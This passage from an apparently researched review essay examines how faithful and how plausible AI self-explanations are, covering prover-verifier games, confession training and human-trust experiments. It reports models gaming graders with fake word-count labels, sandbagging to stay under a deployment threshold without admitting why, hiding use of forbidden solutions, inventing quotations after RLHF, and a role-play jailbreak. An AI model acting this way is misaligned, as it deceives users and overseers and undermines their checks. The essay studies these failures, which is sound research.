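Under this reward, a correct solution that the verifier finds hard to follow gets −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. This probably explains part of the accuracy loss, because it discourages the prover from using correct methods that the verifier doesn't understand. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers then quickly adopted different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

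The game worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

### Human checkers and the legibility tax

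Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to test whether the solutions were easy for people to check. The first solutions came from a model trained only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

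Over successive rounds of the game, by contrast, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct far more often. The training achieved this without human ratings of the solutions, using a small model in place of a hurried person.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60 and 80 per cent. This loss is called the legibility tax. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the game, because developers could stop correctness training early and keep a less accurate but more readable model. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

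Legibility is how easily a reader or a weaker model can follow and check a solution. A solution can be plausible without being legible, because plausibility only requires that it convince people. The sneaky prover's solutions were like this, and they became more deceptive over the rounds. The contractors got worse at spotting the errors, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

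Legibility also differs from faithfulness, because people can check a solution without knowing how the model found it. A model that has memorized 5! = 120 can write out a legible multiplication that played no part in its answer. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility ignores how the prover reasoned, but they consider it more important than an account of the reasoning when the stakes are high, since a user then mainly needs to know whether the answer is correct. This priority suits mathematics, where a reader can check every step. A person refused a loan might also want to know whether the model relied on their postcode, which they could not learn by checking the written argument.

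### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason however it likes and having a second model turn that reasoning into a solution that people can check. They also warned that training a model's own chain of thought to be legible might make the model more likely to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then left this solver unchanged. They trained a second copy of Llama, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a prover-verifier game. The translator's text supports the solver's answer in the faithful role and a wrong answer in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the translator is also given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

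This changes the game's requirements. Kirchner and colleagues required a checkable prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, so a system can be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
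| Prover from an ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, while the ordinary game lost 35 points. Some of that loss may have had another cause. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. The translator started with a finished solution.

Here, "faithful" means only that a translation ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, which 99.8 per cent of translations did on the test problems. A translation that replaced the solver's method with a completely different one could still count as faithful, even though it might be entirely unfaithful by the definition used for self-explanations.

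The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the method works. A translator that copied the solver's text unchanged would score 57.0 per cent and be perfectly faithful in Kim and Lee's sense. The method succeeds only if the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't ask people to check any. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Both results are encouraging, but when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for being convincing, the verifier became harder to fool without any clear benefit to people. However, those human tests also had design flaws.

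The translator also has a problem when the solver is wrong, because it must either argue for the wrong answer or correct it and be counted as unfaithful. Kim and Lee's reward is meant to discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers. If the solver was wrong and the verifier scores the translation one standard deviation above average, the reward is −1. But a below-average score or a changed answer gets −2, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer somewhat convincing than by making it unconvincing.

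### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training one model to produce two outputs, an answer and a confession, with a separate reward for each. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

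A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. This removes the incentive for concealment that Ferreira and colleagues found in Math Book, where a reward model gave correct answers lower scores if the model admitted using a forbidden solution. The answer is still rewarded for correctness, style and helpfulness, so the model can conceal a shortcut there and reveal it in the confession.

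In one example, a user asked for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had missed the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the training included the confession step 25 per cent of the time. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

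As OpenAI words it, the 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have failed to confess about one in 18 instances of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 80 per cent of cases, and more than one in five if it misbehaved in only 20 per cent. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

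The effect on task performance is less clear. OpenAI compared the model with one trained the same way but without confessions. Neither the announcement nor a follow-up post gives the difference in performance. A large loss seems unlikely because, as with other post-hoc explanations, training on confessions can change the answers only as a side effect.

The follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains why a model might be honest even when it could fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes 10 per cent of the time and a trick passes 50 per cent, so the trick earns more reward. If a false confession also fools its judge half the time, a true one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge probably will, because a model that tricked the tests can easily show how it did so.

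A test of this used the same weak judge for both answers and confessions on tasks with word counts. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. Over the same training, the model's confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its failures.

Training helped more on some tests than on others. Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Afterward, the model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken when it had misbehaved. Its reports of good behavior were mostly correct already and changed little.

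Results appeared to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose because OpenAI wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A faithful self-explanation has to include that reason.

Barak and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested whether confessions help a monitor detect the influence of hints and biases. Confessions sometimes helped, but in many cases a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues note that confessions are about wrongdoing, so the test is not well suited to them. A model can follow every instruction and still be swayed by a user's opinion, and it would then have no reason to mention that influence in its confession.

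### When separation removes the tradeoff

Training a separate explainer can't make a finished answering model less accurate, and neither can adding a translator that keeps the solver's answer. But the explainer's training still has to balance whatever other goals its reward includes.

A solver might choose option C because a colleague of the user favours it, and say so in its reasoning. A translator trained to convince a verifier would be rewarded for omitting this admission, because it weakens the case for C. The translation could then be easier to check but less faithful than the original. If the solver never mentioned the colleague, the translator could not disclose the colleague's influence, because it receives only the solver's text, not the computation behind it.

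Chan and colleagues' results give some evidence that access to this computation matters. They trained one version with a separate network for highlighting and another in which the highlighting network shared most of its weights with the answering model. The shared version was more faithful on four of the five datasets, measured by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, though usually by a small margin. The separate version was more plausible on four of the five. In most cases, Admoni and colleagues' tuned explainers, which described the answers of an unchanged model, also kept only part of the gain in faithfulness.

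With confessions, the same model answers and then reports on its answer, so the report can draw on everything the model computed while answering. Training rewards the report separately from the answer, but this helps only if the judge can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. An admission is fairly easy to verify because the judge knows where to look. To verify a report that nothing went wrong, the judge has to check the whole answer, which may be as hard as the original task.

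In Math Book, for example, a model could use the forbidden solution and then report that it had solved the problem on its own. To detect the false report, the judge would need a test like that of Ferreira and colleagues, which compares the model's answers with and without the solution.

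## How convincing explanations affect readers' judgement

Readers of an explanation usually can't rerun the model with part of the prompt removed, as Ferreira and colleagues did. The explanation can then mislead them by making a convincing case for a wrong answer or by misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

A faithful explanation can still convince readers of a wrong answer, for example when a model accurately reports a subtle algebra mistake. An explanation can also be unfaithful when the answer is correct. In Math Book, Llama gave correct answers without mentioning the forbidden solutions it had used. Herrewijnen and colleagues draw much the same distinction, but the experiments they cite on the danger of unfaithful explanations tested whether people believed explanations of wrong answers. Most experiments with readers also test this.

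### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, so that they would have to depend on the explanation. Each participant saw a model's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Each correct judgement earned 25 cents on top of basic pay.

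All the answers came from DeepSeek-R1. Of five groups of 25 people, one saw no explanation. The other four each saw one of R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or post-hoc arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post-hoc arguments.

The researchers measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

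$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

They also asked whether the explanation had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. The last column gives the share of responses in which participants rated it helpful.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct | Rated helpful |
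|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues write that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanations. They suggest that this group knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers, if they accept enough additional right ones. Participants who saw an argument for the answer accepted slightly more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right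 answers.

The share of wrong answers accepted measures the harm more directly, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. By a rough calculation, a gap of up to 14 points between two groups could be due to chance, and every difference in this column is within that range. The rise in right answers accepted, from 60 to about 75 per cent with a chain of thought or a one-sided argument, is more likely to be real.

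The best evidence that a convincing explanation can weaken judgement comes from within the group that saw the chain of thought. The published percentages imply that when participants found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers but only 11 of 49 wrong ones.

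This is probably because people who can't check a calculation judge it by how competent it sounds. A fluent derivation can sound equally competent whether its result is right or wrong, so it makes people more willing to accept the result in either case. Confusing reasoning may alert them to a mistake. Palod and colleagues suggest that chains of thought are persuasive because they resemble the way a human expert works through a problem. They also suspect that training on human preferences has made models good at writing post-hoc explanations that satisfy users.

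Participants may have called the chain of thought helpful because they already believed the answer, so the ratings don't prove that it caused their judgements. The pattern didn't hold for one-sided arguments. Participants judged 59.6 per cent of answers correctly when they found the argument helpful and 50 per cent when they didn't.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 205 participants each saw 40 exam questions with short explanations by a Llama model. The explanation supported a wrong answer for 30 questions and the right answer for the other 10. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

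In about 65 per cent of cases, participants relied on the explanation itself. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers, so participants detected some of the errors.

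Readers detected fewer wrong answers on hard questions, and in some subjects they trusted wrong answers more than right ones. In biology and medicine, average trust was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. In mathematics and logic, it was 3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. Explanations of wrong answers were most convincing when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and displays of empathy were generally less convincing.

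Fan and colleagues didn't test a group without explanations, so their results don't show how much of this trust came from the explanations. They had also removed the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy, and they measured stated trust rather than decisions.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, had earlier measured how much readers believed wrong answers before and after an explanation. For 500 common-sense questions, they chose wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones and prompted models to convince readers that these answers were correct. Three people rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

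The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations. It rose by only 0.06 points with Claude's explanations and 0.10 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant. The explanations often compared the chosen answer favourably with the others or cited only the facts that supported it. For example, when asked what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 wrote that the answer was "definitely" trouble, though control was another option.

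In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) also tested arguments for right answers. They collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of 200 answers, half of them right. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom", the right answer, was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and the argument against it was that people often share one.

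The table gives the average ratings. Those without arguments come from an earlier study by the same team.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA: right | Wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA: right | Wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
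| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. They also lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. In every case, the arguments narrowed the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, even though the questions needed only common sense.

These three experiments show that models can write persuasive arguments for wrong answers when researchers ask them to. They don't show how often models do so unprompted, or whether training makes it more likely.

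### Does preference training make models more misleading?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference optimization. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

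For the story questions, the researchers used either a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot responses, or one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked code. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The researchers used 250 questions for each task.

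The table shows how the results changed with training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Output approved | Judgements wrong | Wrong output approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
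| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models hardly became more accurate. Each question had only two possible answers, and with the task-specific reward model, people did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained model defended its wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Before training, for example, it gave a vague argument for a wrong answer about funding open-access journals. After training, it invented quotations full of figures, and an evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its programs became harder to read, but even faulty ones often passed all the tests evaluators wrote.

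Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct output. Accuracy improved, and people approved far fewer additional wrong answers. On the story questions, however, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original paper's code and raised serious doubts about how realistic the training was. It found that the reward models for the story questions were given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could score arguments on how convincing they sounded but not on whether they were true. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases had too little information to answer the question.

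Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas under the original conditions it had fallen slightly as the reward increased. When they used the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the models enough information.

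Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left information out, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Their paper hadn't mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

The human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model and the programming experiment were not repeated. About 30 to 35 per cent of the programming problems were also cut short, which probably matters less. The original evaluations still show that people make more mistakes when a model has learned to sound convincing. But on the story questions, training on the reward was close to training for plausibility alone, because the reward models couldn't check the answers. When reward models could check the answers, training for approval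 also improved accuracy.

### When explanations help readers decide

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments both for and against an answer was the only approach that led them to accept noticeably more right answers and fewer wrong ones, by about 7 percentage points each. The benefit depended on what participants already knew. When they thought they could solve a problem given time, they judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly with both arguments and 47.4 per cent without an explanation. When they had no idea how to solve it, they judged 56.7 per cent correctly with both arguments, 58.9 per cent with the full chain of thought and 46.7 per cent without an explanation. But when they said they already knew the answer, they did worse with both arguments (61.5 per cent) than without an explanation (80.0 per cent). Some of these subgroups were probably very small.

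Palta and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their participants could already tell right answers from wrong ones, and seeing both arguments narrowed the gap between their ratings of the two. Two-sided arguments may therefore help people who have no firm opinion but create doubt in people who have good reasons for theirs.

The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. If 90 per cent had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have judged about 72 per cent of answers correctly with the full chain of thought and 66 per cent with arguments on both sides. Explanations that make people more likely to accept answers do little harm when few answers are wrong, although they make the remaining errors harder to catch.

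Evidence that readers can check may help them more than a better argument. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, citations and statistics made wrong answers more credible. A citation that readers can't check may only make an explanation look authoritative.

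Readers also need enough time to check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could look for a quotation in the story, but they had three minutes and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. Less time may be enough when a solution is easy to follow, as in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game.

A warning or similar measure can reduce trust in right answers as well as wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several ways to stop people relying too much on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice.

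### False accounts of how the answer was reached

None of these experiments on trust and approval tested whether people decide differently after a faithful explanation than after an unfaithful explanation of the same answer, so they don't show what harm a false account of the model's reasoning does when the answer is right.

Palod and colleagues' helpfulness ratings suggest that readers don't recognize when an explanation played no part in producing a model's answer. Participants found DeepSeek-V3's one-sided arguments the most informative about R1's decisions, although V3 was only guessing at justifications and had no part in producing R1's answers. They gave the lowest ratings to R1's own chain of thought.

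Palod and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Manasi Sharma and colleagues that compared genuine and unfaithful explanations. People who saw the two kinds separately found the responses equally trustworthy with either one. The experiment did not measure whether people made worse decisions.

Readers can also misunderstand reasoning that did influence the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They used counterfactual measurements to determine the correct choices. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Even when most participants agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42 per cent of the time. Making the text more faithful may therefore not be enough for readers to understand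 how the model reached its answer.

Hong and Roth found that explanations are more useful when people only have to predict a model's other answers. Prediction is a more practical test of whether an explanation misleads, because people who believe a false explanation will often expect the wrong behaviour in the next case. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, more plausible explanations were hardly any better for prediction than less plausible ones.

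A false belief about how a system decides can also affect whether people support its use. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a predictive model that discriminated by race and gender. Participants who saw the most explanatory material followed 89.3 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 75.3 per cent in the other groups. The two groups with the most material were also the most likely to mistakenly call the model fair, and one participant said it had "no racial or gender bias". The model didn't explain itself in words, so the result applies only indirectly to self-explanations.

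## Whether plausibility is a hazard or a legitimate second goal

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train for plausibility. Some consider it a hazard because a convincing explanation can lead readers to accept a wrong answer. Others think whether it is a hazard depends on how the explanation is used, or argue that an explanation is worthless unless its readers can make sense of it. Researchers also use "plausibility" to mean different things, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

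### Explanations as warning signs

The case against training for plausibility is that it can hide bad reasoning. People ask for explanations partly to find out when a model relies on the wrong things, which they can do only if bad reasoning looks bad in the explanation. If a model predicts epilepsy from the weekday of the appointment and its explanation cites the weekday, the doctor can see that something is wrong. But training for plausibility rewards sensible-looking explanations whatever the model relied on. If the model learns to cite blood counts while still using the weekday, the doctor loses that warning.

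No single work sets out the whole argument in this form. Jacovi and Goldberg contributed the rule that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. That rule doesn't make plausibility a bad goal, and in the same paper they describe plausibility and faithfulness as useful for different purposes.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. They argue that people who consult a model want to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. Training for plausibility therefore rewards something the reader didn't ask for. When the model is wrong, they say, explaining its decision is like making an innocent mistake, while persuading people that it is correct is like lying.

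They illustrate this with an invented film review, whose author enjoyed learning about the history of Iran but was disappointed that the film was so short. One part of a system selects words from the review, and another classifies the review from those words alone. The selector has learned to imitate the words that people highlight. Suppose "Iran" is a strong sign of a negative review in the training data. People would avoid giving that as a reason, so the selector predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but sends the classifier the word "disappointed". To a reader, the system appears to have made a harmless mistake about one word, and there is no reason to suspect a prejudice against Iran.

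Readers may look no further once an explanation makes sense to them. *Sensible AI* (2022) applies the ideas of organizational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people need a good story more than an accurate one. In its example, a radiologist uses a model that relies on spurious correlations, and might not try to interpret the model's heat map accurately if the map already seems plausible.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a plausibility score can penalize a faithful explanation. They trained a linear model to recognize handwritten digits. Each pixel adds a known amount to each digit's score, so a map of these amounts is faithful by construction. Their plausibility score was the percentage of maps in which the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit, and it started at 100 per cent. They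 then changed the weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most and added the same amount to every digit's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the plausibility score fell to zero. Wang and Wang conclude that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, because they may reveal that the model works implausibly.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the corner pixel raises every digit's score equally and so doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of how people explain things to one another, reports that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. If a reader asks why the model chose 7 rather than 1, an explanation that cites the digit's strokes would be both more plausible and more accurate than one that cites the corner pixel.

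Wang and Wang's other demonstration doesn't have this problem. They altered photographs in ways too small for people to see, so that an untrained network classified 99.96 per cent of them correctly. Heat maps for this network looked much less sensible than those for a trained one. A faithful map probably should look odd here, since the network had never learned to recognize objects.

### Can convincing explanations improve decisions?

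Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or train explainable AI (XAI) methods. They cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used by 62 of the 181 papers that measured explanations numerically. They compare an explanation method to an opposition party, whose job is to find fault, so rewarding it for making the model look good would defeat its purpose.

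Their main example is a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a more plausible style of explanation leads doctors to accept its predictions in an extra 5 per cent of cases. If the explanations are equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong, a tenth of these extra acceptances, or 0.5 per cent of all cases, will be mistakes.

The obvious reply is that the doctors also accept right predictions in a further 4.5 per cent of cases. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how they would have done without the model. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *m* the model's. Let *f*ᵣ be the share of the model's right answers that the person accepts, and *f*𝓌 the share of its wrong ones. Assume that a person who rejects an answer falls back on their own judgement, which is equally good whether or not the model was right. Their accuracy together is then:

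$$t = h + m(1-h)f_r - h(1-m)f_w$$

The second term is the gain from accepting right answers that the person would have missed. The third is the loss from accepting wrong answers when the person would have been right. The table below uses invented acceptance rates for a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and a model that is right 90 per cent.

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy together |
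|---|---|---|---|
| Less plausible | 70% | 70% | 87.0% |
| More plausible | 95% | 95% | 89.5% |
| Plausible mainly when the model is right | 95% | 40% | 93.9% |

In the first two rows, plausibility has no relation to correctness, and joint accuracy is a weighted average of 80 and 90 per cent. Jin and colleagues prove that in this situation the person and the model together can never outperform the better of the two alone. More plausible explanations improve decisions here only by bringing the person closer to accepting all the model's answers. If the model were right only 60 per cent of the time, the same change would lower joint accuracy from 66 to 61 per cent.

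The theorem assumes that plausibility is independent of correctness, which isn't quite true of language models. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers than wrong ones. But training can weaken this link. After Wen and colleagues trained their models, people approved many more wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as a means to an end. They would allow training that makes explanations more plausible when the model is right and less plausible when it is wrong, as in the last row of the table. They would also allow training a model to rely on features people consider relevant, because this changes how the model decides. They object to training an explanation to present such features when the model may not use them.

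That distinction is clear when one program classifies an image and another explains the result, but less clear for a language model. Training a chain of thought to resemble human reasoning could change what the model relies on, or only what it writes. Training a post-hoc explanation mainly changes what the model writes, so the argument that plausibility is a hazard is strongest there.

A careful doctor can reach a wrong diagnosis for good reasons, and so can a model. Jin and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion always violate logic. A valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but plausible premises can be false, and medical evidence rarely proves a diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a well-reasoned mistake would look plausible even if the model had never been trained to give plausible explanations, so readers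 can't catch every error by looking for bad reasons.

### Medicine, law and teaching

Agarwal and colleagues think the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use. They say explanations must be faithful in healthcare, finance and law, where mistakes have serious consequences, but they give priority to plausibility in storytelling, creative work and teaching. They also suggest that training on human feedback in effect optimizes for plausibility, so current models may be poorly suited to high-stakes uses.

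Agarwal and colleagues give an example from safety training. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make a dangerous substance and cited two words in the request as the important ones. When the user put the same request inside a sentimental role-play, the model complied, although both words were still there. They infer that the words weren't the real basis for the refusal. This doesn't follow, because the words could have decided the first case and the role-play could have outweighed them in the second. Still, a user who believed the explanation would have expected a refusal both times.

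Their case for plausibility in teaching rests on the 5! example, in which a student needs to see the multiplication. But the worked solution is probably not a self-explanation, because the student wants to know why 5! is 120, not why the model gave that answer.

In Miller's distinction, a justification shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. The worked multiplication is a justification, and it is correct whatever the model did internally. It would misrepresent the model's reasoning only if the model claimed to have found the answer this way. The solution does need to be correct and easy to follow, not just convincing, because a student would struggle to notice a convincing mistake.

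The need for faithfulness depends more on the question than on the field. Some questions in teaching do call for a self-explanation. Miller mentions a student who asks why they got only 50 per cent in an exam. If a model marked the exam, the student is asking about the model's decision, and a sensible reason that played no part in the mark would mislead them. In medicine, a doctor who asks which findings point to epilepsy is asking for medical evidence, and needs an account of the model only if they ask why it predicted epilepsy.

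Agarwal and colleagues could reply that the stakes still matter, since few people would care why a storytelling model chose a dragon. This is a good reason to spend less effort on faithfulness in some uses, but not to reward a false account. Their own recommendations support this distinction, since for teaching and creative work they ask for more plausible explanations that still retain the model's underlying decision process.

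### Explanations that people can use

The argument for treating plausibility as a second goal is that people can't learn from an explanation they can't follow. Miller describes explanation as a social act in which one person passes on knowledge, taking into account what they think the other already knows. People therefore don't expect a complete list of causes. When they ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary, but everyone already knows about the oxygen, which is present at every launch.

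On this view, an explanation must be true to be good, but truth is not sufficient. Miller defines truth loosely, however, and includes facts the listener merely considers likely. A false reason that the listener readily believes would meet this condition, and this is the case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg.

Miller also describes an experiment in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the real causes they included. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system but required more effort. Correct but incomplete ones were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be correct, be complete and not overwhelm people. Miller notes that the last piece of advice conflicts with the other two.

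Researchers who see plausibility as a hazard also have evidence that faithfulness isn't enough. In the two-part systems that Jacovi and Goldberg studied, the first part selects words from the input and the second part sees only those words, so researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation. But the first part could make the decision itself and pass it on in a code, for example by selecting commas for one answer and full stops for another. The explanation would still count as faithful, but the reader would learn nothing from it.

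To test this, they tried to predict such systems' decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system that classified film reviews, the predictions were correct 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the positions carried information about the answer, though it doesn't prove that the system used a code. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation should be faithful and work in the way its readers assume. Readers can then decide for themselves whether the reasoning is plausible.

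Explanations can also fail because people don't use them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real work, and that people often generate and discard them without taking meaningful action.

But writing for human readers also has risks. Miller describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease rather than several, even when the combination was more probable. Telling them how common each disease was weakened this preference but didn't remove it. A model trained on people's ratings could learn to name a single cause when several had influenced its answer.

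Miller also allows that persuasion might sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, for example if a more convincing explanation would lead someone to act in a positive way. Jacovi and Goldberg use Miller's work to argue the opposite. They agree with him that the explainer's goals can differ from the listener's, but they think the listener's should take priority. Their position is stronger for self-explanations, because a user who asks why a model gave an answer hasn't agreed to let the developer steer them.

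### Acting on an explanation or weighing an argument

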